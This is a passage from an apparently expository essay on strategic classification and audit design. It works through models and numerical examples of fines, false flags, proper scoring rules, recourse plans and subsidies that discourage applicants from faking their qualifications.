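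For other patterns of recourse costs, the 2023 paper shows that total fines lie between

BC[1 − F(2B(C + u)/n)] and 2BC[1 − F(B(C + u)/n)].

The factor BC is what the bank would collect if every audit caught a liar, and the expressions in brackets reflect the chance that an audit catches one. A bank that introduces audits gradually could therefore collect more from its applicants halfway through than under light or full enforcement.

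### Simulations with four datasets

The 2023 paper also tests its policies in simulations based on four public datasets: Adult Income (census records), Law School (records of students through the bar exam), and German Credit and Lending Club (both on borrowers). For each dataset, the decision maker estimated who deserved approval, using logistic regression in one set of runs and a small neural network in another. The cost of recourse was the distance between a person's original and improved features.

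In the Adult Income and Law School runs, approval was worth 1 to everyone, and the decision maker gained 1 for approving a qualified person and lost 1 for approving an unqualified one. In the two credit datasets, approval was worth more to people with lower income and savings, and the lender's payoff was the total that approved borrowers repaid. One set of runs held the fine at 1 and varied the audit budget. The other held the budget at one audit for every ten applicants and varied γ, which led the decision maker to choose different fines.

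As predicted, total fines were highest at moderate budgets and fine levels. The decision maker's payoff rose as more people chose recourse. Applicants' peak spending on recourse exceeded their peak fines, because people took up expensive recourse only after lying had become costly. When subsidies lowered recourse costs more effectively, the decision maker spent a larger share of its budget on them and earned more.

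The credit simulations cover a case that the formulas for fines do not, in which approval is worth more to some applicants than to others. The theory's patterns still held with realistic differences between applicants. But the people in the data never faced an audit. The simulation assigned each of them the choice with the highest payoff and counted recourse as a real improvement in their qualifications, so the results can't show whether actual borrowers would respond to an announced audit rate by paying off their debts.

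### Larger claims and the worst outcome

Many benefits come in several sizes, such as a small, medium or large payment, and a false claim to a larger payment brings in more. Das and colleagues study this case without recourse. In their model, the agency announces an audit probability for each level of claim, and applicants then choose what to report. If several outcomes are stable, Das and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the one that is worst for the agency.

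If the benefit for claim k is pay(k), the penalty is pen(k) and the audit probability is pₖ, a liar expects

pay(k) − pₖ pen(k).

This doesn't depend on who she is, so all liars agree on which lies are best. People who would get less than this best payoff by telling the truth will lie, and people who would get more will be honest. The agency can hold the payoff from every lie to the same value v by setting

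pₖ = (pay(k) − v)/pen(k).

Checking one claim more than this would waste audits, because liars would simply make another claim.

Suppose the three levels pay 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty is always the payment plus 1.5. To make lying worth no more than the smallest honest payment, the agency sets v = 1. It then audits no small claims, 29% of medium claims and 44% of large ones. If it accepts lies from people who deserve the smallest payment, it can set v = 2 and audit only 22% of large claims and none of the others.

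These rates leave some applicants indifferent between lying and honesty, which hurts the agency if they choose whichever is worse for it. In a two-level example from Das and colleagues, half of the applicants deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2. If the audit rate for the larger claim is below 25%, everyone makes that claim. Above 25%, everyone tells the truth, and the agency's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, those who deserve the smaller payment are indifferent, and the agency's payoff in the worst case is only 0.25. The agency should therefore audit slightly more often than the formula requires. There is no single best rate, because any rate above 25% is worse than one slightly closer to 25%.

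The agency can find a nearly optimal plan by comparing a limited set of candidates. Each is defined by the lowest group that will tell the truth and the claim that all lower groups will make, so the number of candidates grows with the square of the number of claim levels. An agency that doesn't know how many people belong to each group can learn from repeated rounds, and its average loss compared with the best fixed plan shrinks towards zero.

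The best audit plan may allow some lying, because audits can cost more than they save. In simulations by Das and colleagues, when most applicants deserved the highest payment, letting everyone claim it cost less than auditing enough to stop the others from lying. An agency that cared only about its own payoff also audited more and allowed fewer lies than one that maximised total welfare. A payment to a liar is a loss to the agency, but total welfare also counts the liar's gain.

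In the 2023 model, by contrast, the two decision makers agreed. The public-spirited one counted how many people preferred recourse and gave no weight to what applicants lost. If it had also considered applicants' payoffs, the two might have disagreed there too.

An agency could also wait for the reports before setting its audit rates, and audit more if suspiciously many people claimed the largest payment. Das and colleagues prove that waiting brings no advantage under certain conditions. The agency must be able to buy as many audits as it wants at a fixed price, and there must be so many applicants that no single report changes the overall pattern. The penalty must also grow no faster than the payment, so that a claim worth twice as much carries at most twice the penalty. A penalty equal to the payment plus a flat fee meets this condition.

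Applicants respond only to the audit rates they end up facing, so any pattern of reports that a flexible plan can sustain would also be stable if the agency had announced those rates from the start. A flexible plan could still help by letting the agency threaten to audit everyone if an undesirable pattern appeared. When the penalty condition holds, the agency doesn't need this threat, because small adjustments to fixed rates are enough to rule out the undesirable patterns.

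With a strict budget, however, the agency must respond to the reports, since it may receive fewer claims at some level than it had planned to audit. It also needs a minimum number of audits. In the three-level example, the best honest alternative to the top payment of 3 is 2, and the penalty for a false top claim is 4.5. If the agency can audit no more than 1/4.5 of all applicants, or about 222 in 1,000, then under any plan it is a stable outcome for everyone to claim the top payment. In that case, the agency does best to use all its audits on top claims.

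Das and colleagues also connect their model to the earlier result on truthful reporting. If the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, auditing all accepted reports at the same rate leaves the smallest incentive to lie.

### The assumption that audits reveal the truth

All three models assume that an audit always shows whether a report is true. Estornell and colleagues suggest that caseworkers could interview people who know an applicant and ask about drinking or drug use, and their model treats the findings as fact. Das and colleagues leave noisy and partial verification to future work. The false-flag ratio α is therefore zero in all three models, so an audit never harms a truthful person.

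This assumption matters most when the policy succeeds. Equal auditing doesn't try to single out liars, so as people stop lying, a growing share of audits falls on truthful people. With 250 audits in the earlier table, all 1,000 applicants improve and nobody pays a fine. The bank must still keep auditing a quarter of them, because they would go back to lying if it stopped. If its audits wrongly flagged 4% of true reports, about 10 people who had done what the bank asked would lose their cards and pay a fine of 3 each. Total fines would be about 30, and truthful people would pay nearly all of them.

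## The case for more checks, smaller penalties and protection of the truthful

When checks can be wrong, some truthful people are penalized. A harsher penalty harms them more, and the risk of being wrongly flagged gives everyone less reason to be honest. The decision maker may therefore do better to check more often and punish less, or to adopt a rule under which truthful people never lose anything.

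### How false flags weaken deterrence

As the lender's example showed, false flags raise the detection probability that the bank needs. If truthful applicants face them at rate αp, the loan applicant has no reason to fake when

(1 − α)pΔ ≥ D.

For the asset fake, D is 0.4 and Δ is 2. If α is 0.25, the required detection probability rises from 20% to about 27%, so the bank must make a third more checks to deter her.

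This condition has a counterpart in the economics of law enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, consider a person whom the authorities investigate with some probability, here called m. The authorities let a guilty person go with probability ε₁ and punish an innocent one with probability ε₂. If the fine is f, the person breaks the law only when he gains more from it than

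(1 − ε₁ − ε₂)mf.

For the bank, m is the share of applications it checks. Suppose, as before, that it checks a quarter of them, misses 20% of false reports and wrongly flags 4% of true ones. With Δ at 2, the applicant expects to lose 0.76 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.38 more by faking than by telling the truth. She gains 0.4 by faking, so she fakes. The bank has to check just over 26% of applications to stop her.

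Polinsky and Shavell credit a 1986 article by the economist Ivan Png with emphasising that missed lies and false flags both weaken deterrence. Deterrence depends only on the difference between what a liar and a truthful person expect to lose. A missed lie lowers the liar's expected loss, and a false flag raises the truthful person's. In the standard theory, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note, convicting an innocent person therefore weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one.

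The equivalence holds only for deterrence, and a decision maker that also cares about harm to truthful people can accept more of one error to reduce the other. Polinsky and Shavell note that a higher standard of proof protects innocent people but presumably lets more guilty ones go. Suppose the bank demands stronger evidence before it acts, so that it misses 30% of lies instead of 20% but wrongly flags 1% of true reports instead of 4%. To deter the applicant, it must now check 29% of applications instead of 26%. If it receives 10,000 truthful applications, it makes about 270 more checks, and the number of people it wrongly flags falls from 105 to 29.

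False flags can also make honest effort pointless. Earning the credential is worth 0.4 − αpΔ to the applicant, where αpΔ is her expected loss from a false flag, and faking it is worth 0.8 − pΔ. If α is 0.6, faking is worth more than earning the credential until pΔ reaches 1. But when pΔ is only 0.8, faking is worth nothing and earning the credential is worth 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. She therefore fakes when checks are light and gives up when they are heavy, and no level of checking leads her to earn the credential. The same is true whenever α exceeds 0.5.

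Png's article also offered a remedy. According to Chakraborty and McAfee, in *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, it showed that when courts make both kinds of error, a subsidy is needed as well as a penalty to get people to behave as society would like. The lender's example suggests why. When α is 0.25 and the bank checks just enough to deter the asset fake, a truthful applicant expects to lose about 0.13 to false flags. The bank could offset this average loss by paying 0.13 to everyone who applies. Applicants would receive the payment whether they faked or earned the credential, so it wouldn't affect that choice. An applicant the bank wrongly flags would still lose 2 and get only 0.13 back.

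Chakraborty and McAfee find more generally that a penalty based on imperfect evidence can give people the same incentives, at least approximately, as a penalty based on the truth. This holds if people are indifferent to risk and the evidence distinguishes every pattern of behaviour that the ideal penalty would treat differently. A simple flag is enough to separate liars from truthful people as long as α is below 1. But if the check flags small and large lies equally often, a penalty based on the flag alone will be the same on average for both.

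They also show that the decision maker usually can't treat the evidence as if it were the truth. Suppose the harm from speeding equals the square of the speed above the limit, and a driver is 10 miles an hour over. If the radar is equally likely to read 5 or 15, a fine equal to the measured harm averages (25 + 225)/2 = 125, although the true harm is 100. When the measurement is noisy, a fine that rises steeply with the size of a discrepancy overcharges people in the same way.

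### Why errors alone do not favour small penalties

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if people are indifferent to risk, the best fine is the largest one possible, even when innocent people are sometimes punished. Suppose a check wrongly flags a truthful applicant 10% of the time (α = 0.1). If the penalty Δ is 2 and the chance of a check p is 20%, she has a 2% chance of losing 2, an average loss of 0.04. If Δ is 10 and p is 4%, she has a 0.4% chance of losing 10, and her average loss is the same. Fakers' average loss is also the same in both cases, but the bank makes 80% fewer checks in the second. Becker's argument for severe penalties therefore still holds when checks wrongly flag people, if only average losses matter.

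The argument for fewer checks and larger penalties fails if truthful people dislike risk. Most people would rather face a 2% chance of losing $2,000 than a 0.4% chance of losing $10,000, although the expected loss is $40 in both cases. Becker counted this dislike as a reason for severity, but when checks err, truthful people bear the risk too, and Polinsky and Shavell observe that truthful people often far outnumber violators. Sparing them this risk can therefore justify a much smaller fine.

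Block and Sidak apply this reasoning to price fixing in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*. Because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake competitive behaviour for collusion, they argue that threatening price fixers with exorbitant penalties that are hardly ever imposed is not the best use of society's enforcement resources.

The fear of a false finding also changes how honest people behave. Polinsky and Shavell report that people often have a motive to take excessive precautions against being found at fault by mistake. An honest loan applicant might collect far more documents than the bank needs. She might also leave out true income that is hard to prove, and the bank would then have less information about her.

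Polinsky and Shavell also give two reasons, unrelated to errors, for smaller penalties. One is that a single check often uncovers several kinds of violation, as when a tax auditor reads a whole return. Suppose the bank can set Δ no higher than 10, and some applicants would gain 2 by faking on a large loan. The bank then needs a detection probability of 20% to deter them. If the same checks cover small loans, where an applicant would gain 0.4 by faking, a Δ of 2 is enough for those loans. Raising it to 10 wouldn't let the bank run fewer checks, because it would still need them for large loans.

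Maximum penalties for small lies also remove the incentive to avoid large ones. If the bank would take everything from an applicant who overstated her income by $1,000, someone who has already decided to lie might as well overstate it by $50,000. Penalties that rise with the size of the lie give people a reason to keep it small, an effect economists call *marginal deterrence*. Penalties for small lies may have to be quite low to achieve this, and some people will then tell small lies.

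### The level of checking that does the most good

A bank may check too much even if each penalty is modest. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study this in a simple model where a share q of the population is qualified and has no need to fake. The rest can only fake or stay away. Since those who stay away can't be flagged, the condition for deterring them from faking is pΔ ≥ D, without the factor 1 − α. Only qualified people can be falsely flagged, and they expect u₊ − αpΔ from applying.

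The unqualified stop faking once the detection level p reaches D/Δ. The qualified stop applying once p exceeds u₊/(αΔ), the level at which the expected loss from false flags equals the value of approval. Suppose half of 1,000 people are qualified, approval is worth 1, D is 0.4, α is 0.25 and the penalty is 9, so that Δ is 10. The two levels are then 4% and 40%. A decision is correct if the bank approves a qualified person or doesn't approve an unqualified one.

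| Detection probability | Unqualified people | Qualified people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 500 fake and succeed | All 500 gain approval | 500 |
| Just under 4% | All fake, and the bank catches 20 | The bank wrongly flags 5 | 515 |
| 4% | All stay away | The bank wrongly flags 5 | 995 |
| 20% | All stay away | The bank wrongly flags 25 | 975 |
| 40% | All stay away | The bank wrongly flags 50 | 950 |
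| Above 40% | All stay away | All stay away | 500 |

The bank's accuracy peaks at 4%, the lowest level that deters faking. Above that level no fakers are left to deter, so extra checks can only harm qualified people. Above 40% the bank does no better than it would without any checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the lowest level that deters faking is always the best, provided that deterring the unqualified at that level beats approving everyone. Under a similar condition, it is also best for social welfare, which also counts the harm to people whom the bank wrongly accuses.

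The size of the penalty determines whether truthful people ever stay away. If the penalty in this example were 1 instead of 9, the bank would need a detection probability of 20% to stop the fakers. But qualified applicants would still apply however much the bank checked, because a truthful applicant would expect to lose only 0.5 even if the bank caught every faker.

The peak is so sharp because everyone in the model faces the same costs. In a simulation of 200,000 people, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the cost of faking vary between 0.05 and 0.8, and let qualified people have alternatives worth between 0 and 0.9. Δ was 6 and the false-flag ratio was 0.22. The qualified people with the best alternatives begin to leave at a detection probability of about 8%, and about 12% of the qualified have left by the time the bank deters the last faker, at about 16%. Accuracy still has a peak, but a real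 bank would probably lose some honest customers before reaching it.

### Who bears the harm of a false flag

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also ask which mix of checks and penalties a decision maker would choose. They compare a firm that ignores the harm from false accusations with a *social planner*, an imagined authority that counts everyone's gains and losses. Both want to deter fakers at the least cost, so both set p = D/Δ.

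Let each unit of detection cost c. The firm also loses a qualified customer whenever it raises a false flag, and this happens to a share qαp of the population. With faking deterred, the firm's payoff is

1 − (qα + c)D/Δ.

The second term shrinks as Δ grows, so the firm chooses the largest penalty the law allows. The firm loses one good customer to each false flag, whether that customer then pays $100 or $10,000.

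The planner also subtracts the harm to the person accused. Suppose that each false flag does harm κΔ²/2, where κ measures how much weight this harm deserves. The square means that doubling what a person loses makes the harm four times as great. Multiplying by the share of people whom the firm wrongly flags, qαD/Δ, gives a total harm of

κqαDΔ/2.

A harsher penalty reduces the number of false flags in proportion to Δ but raises the harm of each in proportion to Δ², so total harm rises in proportion to Δ. The planner stops raising the penalty where a further increase would add as much harm as it saves in checks and lost customers. Setting the slope of the planner's payoff to zero gives

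Δ* = √[2(qα + c)/(κqα)].

Suppose half of the population is qualified, α is 0.1, c is 0.05, κ is 0.5, D is 0.4 and the law caps Δ at 10. Then Δ* = √8, or about 2.83. For a population of 10,000, with one correct decision as the unit of value, the two choices are:

| | Planner's choice | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes (Δ) | 2.83 | 10 |
| Detection probability (p) | 14% | 4% |
| Cost of checks | 71 | 20 |
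| Truthful people wrongly flagged | 71 | 20 |
| Harm to each of them | 2 | 25 |
| Total harm to them | 141 | 500 |

The firm's policy does about 3.5 times as much total harm to truthful people as the planner's would, even though it wrongly accuses fewer of them. The harsher penalty saves the firm about 100 in checks and lost customers but adds about 360 to that harm. Counting only false flags would therefore make the firm's policy look kinder than the planner's.

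The best penalty doesn't depend on D. If faking became twice as tempting, the planner would keep Δ at 2.83 and raise the detection probability from 14% to 28%. A firm already at the legal cap would also have to check twice as often, but it would start from a much lower rate.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti relate the result to the trade-off between probability and severity in Becker's article and in the survey by Shavell and Polinsky (2000), *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. As in that literature, the answer depends on whether a large loss is disproportionately bad. If harm rose only in proportion to Δ, total harm would be the same for every mix and the planner would agree with the firm. The squared term is an assumption, though a plausible one for people with little money, who can be evicted after losing a month's rent but usually not after losing a tenth of it.

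The planner's choice also depends on how accurate the checks are. If α fell from 0.1 to 0.01, Δ* would rise to about 6.6 and the planner would need a detection probability of only 6%. More accurate checks therefore justify harsher penalties, and with a perfect check the planner would choose the maximum penalty, as in the case for severity. Cheaper checks justify milder penalties, but Δ* would still be 2 even if checks cost nothing, because each additional check loses some good customers.

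Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also simulated different mixes of p and Δ for 120,000 people who differed in how much they gained from faking and in how good their alternatives were. Among the mixes that were just enough to deter the person most tempted to fake, the firm's payoff kept rising as the penalty approached its maximum, while welfare peaked at a moderate penalty.

Another simulation in the paper's appendix seems to show the reverse, with the firm checking more than the planner would. It has 12,000 applicants and lets the firm choose how much weight to give a fakeable feature, what score to require and how often to check. Checks are error-prone, and their false-flag ratio, about 0.4 for a typical qualified applicant, rises with the share of the score that comes from the fakeable feature. The firm's payoff peaks at a detection probability of about 80%, and welfare peaks at about 75%.

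The two simulations differ because the second fixes what each applicant would lose if caught, so the firm can't replace checks with a harsher penalty. Since the firm ignores the harm of false flags, it checks slightly too much. A regulator that capped penalties without holding firms responsible for false accusations might therefore move them from too few checks to slightly too many. Even with these errors, the best policy with checks did at least as well as the best scoring rule without them.

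### A guarantee for truthful people

The planner accepts some harm to truthful people in exchange for other benefits, whereas Meir and colleagues make protecting truthful people a fixed requirement. In their home exam, no truthful student may receive less than her true score, whatever the other students do. Honesty must also be each student's best choice, and no grade may fall below −ξ.

Meir and colleagues want the guarantee to hold even when others lie, because some people will lie under any scheme and truthful students shouldn't suffer for it. Those who lie may reason badly, make mistakes, fail to see why honesty benefits them, or be unable to confirm that the teacher follows the announced rules.

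The scheme with a minimum grade of γ, described earlier, meets all three requirements. The teacher retests a student who claims a score t above this cut-off with probability

(t − γ)/(t + ξ).

With γ at 0.4 and ξ at 0, the teacher retests half of those who claim 0.8. A liar gets 0.8 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.4. If ξ is 0.8, the teacher needs to retest only a quarter of them, because a liar then gets 0.8 three quarters of the time and −0.8 otherwise, which also averages 0.4. Every exaggerated claim earns a liar exactly γ on average, and an honest student always gets at least γ, so nobody gains by lying.

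The price of the guarantee is that the teacher overpays students with low scores. With γ at 0.4, a student who deserves 0.1 gets 0.4, while everyone who deserves more than 0.4 gets exactly the right grade. Raising γ reduces retests but increases the overpayment. If students' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas of Meir and colleagues give these results:

| Cut-off γ | Average overpayment | Students retested when ξ = 0 | Students retested when ξ = 0.8 |
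|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 48% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 23% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 9% | 5% |

A low cut-off gives most of the saving. When ξ is 0, a cut-off of 0.2 removes more than half of the retests, at an average cost of 0.02 per student.

No scheme that meets the three requirements can do better. Under any such scheme, some lie has the highest average payoff, γ. Honest students must get at least γ, since otherwise they would tell that lie, so the scheme gives everyone who deserves less than γ more than they deserve. An honest student who isn't retested must also get at least her true score. The teacher can't tell her from a liar who makes the same claim, so an unchecked liar gets at least the claimed score too. To hold the liar's average payoff down to γ, the teacher must retest the claim with probability at least (t − γ)/(t + ξ), which is what the cut-off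 scheme does.

Meir and colleagues apply the scheme to tax audits, using the distribution of US taxpayers across tax brackets in 2013. The "grade" is the share of income that a person keeps. Nobody owed more than 40%, so the authorities can set γ at 0.6 without undercharging anyone, and they need to audit 30% of taxpayers. If they cap the top rate at 25%, they need to audit only 14.6%, and the average rate falls by 0.3 percentage points. The cap benefits people with the highest tax rates. In both cases ξ is 0, which is still a severe penalty because a cheat with a grade of 0 loses all of her income.

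The teacher can choose a cut-off without knowing how scores are distributed. She works out γ for each student from what the other students report, so no student can influence their own cut-off. With n students, this adds at most 1/n to the average overpayment and requires no extra retests.

The guarantee protects people whose reports are exactly right. A student who honestly misjudges her score by a single mark gets −ξ if the teacher retests her, and so does a student who claims less than her true score but more than γ. In a benefit system, the same rule would treat a typing error as fraud unless the agency allowed a margin for mistakes or let people correct them.

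### When the check is noisy

The cut-off scheme also needs retests that always reveal the true score. Suppose a student deserves 0.8 but is equally likely to score 0.7 or 0.9 on any given day. No retest returns 0.8, so she always appears to have lied. With γ at 0.4, she expects 0.4 when she tells the truth, the same as someone who deserves nothing and claims 0.8. The false-flag ratio is 1, and the scheme punishes truthful students and gives them no reason to be truthful.

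Meir and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement for noisy retests. A truthful student must get at least her true level on average, though not necessarily every time. They build their schemes from *proper scoring rules*, which are formulas that reward a claim according to how well it matches a later result. One example gives a student who claims x and then scores s a reward of 2sx − x². If her true average is t, her expected reward is

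t² − (x − t)².

The student does best by claiming x = t, however much her scores vary. The teacher never has to decide whether anyone lied. Small errors bring only small losses, since a claim that misses the true average by 0.1 loses her 0.01 on average.

The teacher can't simply apply this formula to a random sample and give everyone else the score they claim. Unchecked students would have a reason to exaggerate, and Meir and colleagues show that removing it would require retesting everyone. In their simplest working scheme, the teacher retests a student who claims x with probability x. An unchecked student gets x + 1/4, and a retested one gets 2s − 3/4. Averaging over both cases gives

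1/4 + t² − (x − t)²,

so honesty is again the best choice. A student who deserves 0.8 expects 0.89 if she says so and 0.85 if she claims 1.

An honest student's expected grade exceeds her true level t by (t − 1/2)², which is never negative. The excess is zero for a student who deserves 0.5 and 0.25 for one who deserves 0 or 1. If scores are spread evenly, the excess averages about 0.08, and the teacher retests half of the students.

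The protection is much weaker than under the cut-off scheme. A student who truthfully claims 0.5 gets 0.75 if the teacher doesn't retest her. If the teacher does, and she scores exactly 0.5, she gets 0.25. She then loses half the grade she deserves even though the retest confirmed her claim, and only the average of the two outcomes is fair. The lowest possible grade is −0.75. Luck could even out over an exam with many small parts, but not for a person who applies for a mortgage only once.

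A more general version of the scheme lets the teacher reduce the overpayment as far as she likes, but she must then either retest more students or allow lower grades. Even with substantial penalties, noise greatly increases the number of retests needed. Suppose grades can fall to −1, scores are spread evenly and the teacher accepts an average overpayment of 0.08. She needs to retest about 10% of students when retests are exact, and about 45% under this version when they are noisy. Meir and colleagues have not proved that this version is the best possible for noisy retests, so a better scheme may exist.

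They compared the schemes on the distributions of 2022 SAT scores and 2018 FICO scores, which US lenders use to rate borrowers, and on several artificial distributions. The cut-off scheme worked better when people's scores were closer together, and much better on both real distributions than on evenly spread scores. On the SAT data, exact retests with ξ at 0 gave better results than noisy retests with ξ as high as 4. These results are calculations from known distributions. No students or borrowers took part, so the results can't show whether people would understand that honesty was their best choice.

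The teacher could avoid retests altogether if she knew exactly how many students deserved each grade. If ten students deserve the top grade and twelve claim it, she retests all twelve and applies a scoring rule. If several grades have too many claimants, she retests only those who claim the highest of them. Meir and colleagues prove that the only stable outcome is for everyone to tell the truth, in which case the counts match and the teacher retests nobody. This mechanism works even with noisy retests and without grades below zero. But they call it a toy and think a decision maker is unlikely to have such exact knowledge.

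Without that knowledge, noisy checks are hardest to use on people who can't pay a penalty. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if grades can't fall below zero, no scheme beats a random mixture of testing everyone and giving everyone full marks. To halve the number of retests, the teacher would then have to give full marks to a random half of the students. If scores were spread evenly, grades would be about 0.25 too high on average, compared with about 0.02 for the same number of exact retests.

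## The case for avoiding verification through subsidies or a different decision rule

A decision maker may have to check a large share of applicants if its checks are noisy and applicants can't pay a penalty. It could instead discourage faking without checking claims. Someone could partly subsidize applicants' real improvement, or the decision maker could change its rule so that faking achieves less.

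### How advice helps people fake

The 2023 audit model assumes that every rejected applicant gets a recourse plan, which explains how to win approval. Chen and colleagues argue that a profit-seeking bank would often refuse to give one. Their applicants don't know the bank's rule, but they can see the profiles of accepted people on sites such as GradCafe (for graduate admissions) and LendingClub (for loans). A rejected applicant can copy one of these profiles. Recourse plans are especially useful to copy because each describes the easiest change that wins approval, and so tends to produce a profile just above the threshold.

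In the model, the bank's rule is fixed and the bank chooses which rejected applicants receive plans. Each accepted profile and each plan then becomes public with a fixed probability. An applicant with a plan can follow it, copy the public profile that is easiest to match, or give up if approval is not worth the effort of either. An applicant without a plan can only copy or give up. The bank gains 1 from approving a qualified person and loses 1 from approving an unqualified one.

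Suppose the bank approves scores of 60 or more, the only public profile has a score of 90, and faking costs 0.02 per point. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant. Ten applicants with scores of 30 don't copy the profile, because it would cost them 1.2 each. An applicant with a score of 50 copies it for 0.8, and the bank makes one bad loan. If the bank instead gives her a plan that reaches 60 at a cost of 0.1, she follows it and becomes a good customer. But if she posts the plan online, the other ten can copy a score of 60 for 0.6 each. If there is a 70% chance that she posts it, the bank expects to gain 1 from her and lose 7 on the others, so it does better to withhold the plan and accept the one bad loan.

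Chen and colleagues prove that if the decision rule is better than guessing, the bank's expected profit rises with each person who follows a plan and falls with each who copies a profile. In many cases the bank earns the most by withholding plans from most or all rejected applicants. People who would have improved easily with a plan must then find a harder way to improve, fake a profile or give up.

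*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that keeping a decision rule secret also doesn't stop people from trying to manipulate it. Chen and colleagues may understate the problem, since their applicants can copy only public profiles. A real applicant with a private plan could falsely claim to have followed it.

### What subsidies change

Chen and colleagues propose that a third party pay a share g of everyone's recourse costs. If recourse costs r and the cheapest fake costs f, an applicant with a plan improves when

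(1 − g)r < f,

provided that the left side is also below 1, the value of approval. In the example, suppose it would cost each of the ten low scorers 0.9 to reach 60 honestly. A subsidy of 40% lowers this to 0.54, which is less than the 0.6 it costs to fake. The bank can now give all eleven applicants a plan and gain eleven good customers, so the subsidy removes its reason for secrecy as well as the applicants' reason to fake.

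The paper tests this in simulations on three datasets: Law School, Adult Income and German Credit. Each of the 100 runs used new random costs and a new sample of people, and each profile or plan had a 70% chance of becoming public. At every level of subsidy, when more of the rejected applicants were offered plans, a smaller share of them improved and a larger share manipulated. As the subsidy approached the full cost of recourse, the share who improved approached 100% and manipulation disappeared.

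In the simulations, weak subsidies sometimes widened the gap in how many people improved between white and non-white students, men and women, or younger and older borrowers, while strong subsidies narrowed it. For example, suppose faking costs everyone 0.3, while improving costs 0.4 in one group and 0.6 in the other. Without a subsidy, both groups fake. A 30% subsidy leads only the first group to improve, and the second follows once the subsidy passes 50%. The paper is unclear about the subsidy level at which gaps begin to narrow, because it defines a higher subsidy figure as more help but describes figures of 0.4 or less as strong.

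As in the audit simulations, the computer assigned each person the cheapest action, so the results can't show how real borrowers would respond to an offer of help.

### Whether subsidies need checks

Chen and colleagues say that subsidies require no verification power. But their subsidy goes only to "agents performing recourse", so a funder has to know who those agents are. This may require verification, depending on the form of the subsidy.

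In the lender's example, the credential costs 0.6 and faking assets costs 0.2. If a government pays 0.45 in cash to anyone who says she is working towards the credential, an applicant who earns it ends up with 1 − 0.6 + 0.45 = 0.85. One who fakes her assets and also lies to the government ends up with 1 − 0.2 + 0.45 = 1.25. The gain from faking, D, is still 0.4, so the payment does not change her choice. It also gives other people a reason to make false claims for the money.

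A free course is different because it is worth little to someone who doesn't attend. If tuition makes up half of the credential's cost, free tuition lowers r to 0.3 and D to 0.1. The applicant would still fake if nobody checked, because studying also takes time, but the bank could now deter her with a 5% chance of detection instead of 20%. One of Chen and colleagues' examples, free financial literacy material for anyone who asks the bank for recourse, also needs no check. Their other example, the US Small Business Administration's microloan programme, combines training with loans, which a borrower could spend on something else.

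Some help falls between these cases because it requires some verification, but through someone else's records. For example, a funder can reduce an applicant's debts by paying her creditors directly, or ask to see a credential before rewarding it. A mistake would deny a truthful person the subsidy, which is usually less harmful than a penalty for fraud. Subsidies therefore avoid checks when the help is useful only to people who improve, but not when money is paid on request.

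### The cost of paying people to improve

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that subsidies may be expensive and leave open how to weigh the expense against the benefits. To see how the expense can grow, suppose 1,000 applicants have recourse costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, all of them have plans, faking costs 0.2, and nobody checks.

| Share of recourse cost subsidised | Applicants who improve | Total subsidy |
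|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 50% | 400 | 40 |
| 75% | 800 | 240 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 |

The first 200 extra improvements cost 0.2 each, and the last 200 cost 0.8 each. To reach the people whose recourse is most expensive, the funder must raise the subsidy rate for everyone, including the 200 who would have improved anyway.

Audits could achieve the same result. With Δ at 2, a 40% chance of detection would deter all 1,000 from faking. If each check catches 80% of lies, that takes 500 checks. The subsidy is then cheaper for whoever pays only if a check costs more than 0.8 of what a loan is worth to an applicant, and looking up an income record should cost far less than that. But if the checks wrongly flagged 4% of true reports, they would penalise about 20 truthful people. The subsidy also leaves applicants 400 better off by paying costs they would otherwise bear, so it costs society less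 than its budget.

### When a subsidy makes both groups worse off

A subsidy can also harm the people it is meant to help. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study a decision maker that subsidises a disadvantaged group. Their subsidy lowers the cost of manipulation, whereas Chen and colleagues' lowers the cost of recourse. Their main example is SAT preparation, which they treat as raising a student's score without making her readier for college.

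Group A can raise its scores more easily than group B, but the college must set the same bar for both. Scores run from 0 to 1. Students in group A are qualified if their original score is at least 0.4, and those in group B if it is at least 0.3, since the same original score may reflect more ability in a student who had fewer advantages. At any bar within the sensible range, the college errs only by admitting unqualified students from group A and rejecting qualified ones from group B.

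In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the groups are equally large and the college wants to make as few errors as possible, while also counting the cost of any subsidy. It chooses to pay about 44% of group B's preparation costs and raises its bar:

| | No subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed for admission | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Original scores admitted from group A | 0.272 and above | 0.4 and above |
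| Original scores admitted from group B | 0.3 and above | 0.348 and above |
| Cost to a group B student who starts at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

Without the subsidy, a higher bar would have shut out many qualified students from group B. The subsidy lets more of them reach it, so the college raises the bar to keep out unqualified students from group A. Some qualified students in group B then lose their places, the rest who need to raise their scores pay more even after the subsidy, and no student in either group gains.

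Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious decision maker can prevent this by keeping its standard the same when it offers a subsidy. That protects students, but it may remove the college's reason to pay. At the old bar of 0.398, the same subsidy would let in group B students who started as low as 0.23, below the 0.3 at which they are qualified.

The same harm can't arise in Chen and colleagues' model, because the rule stays fixed. It is also less likely when the subsidy pays for real improvement, since the people it helps pass become better qualified and the decision maker has less reason to reject them. But many kinds of help both improve people's qualifications and help them manipulate the decision. A test preparation course, for example, may teach some mathematics along with tricks for multiple-choice questions. A government that funds such courses would be wise to require colleges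 to keep their standards unchanged.

### The burden of a higher bar

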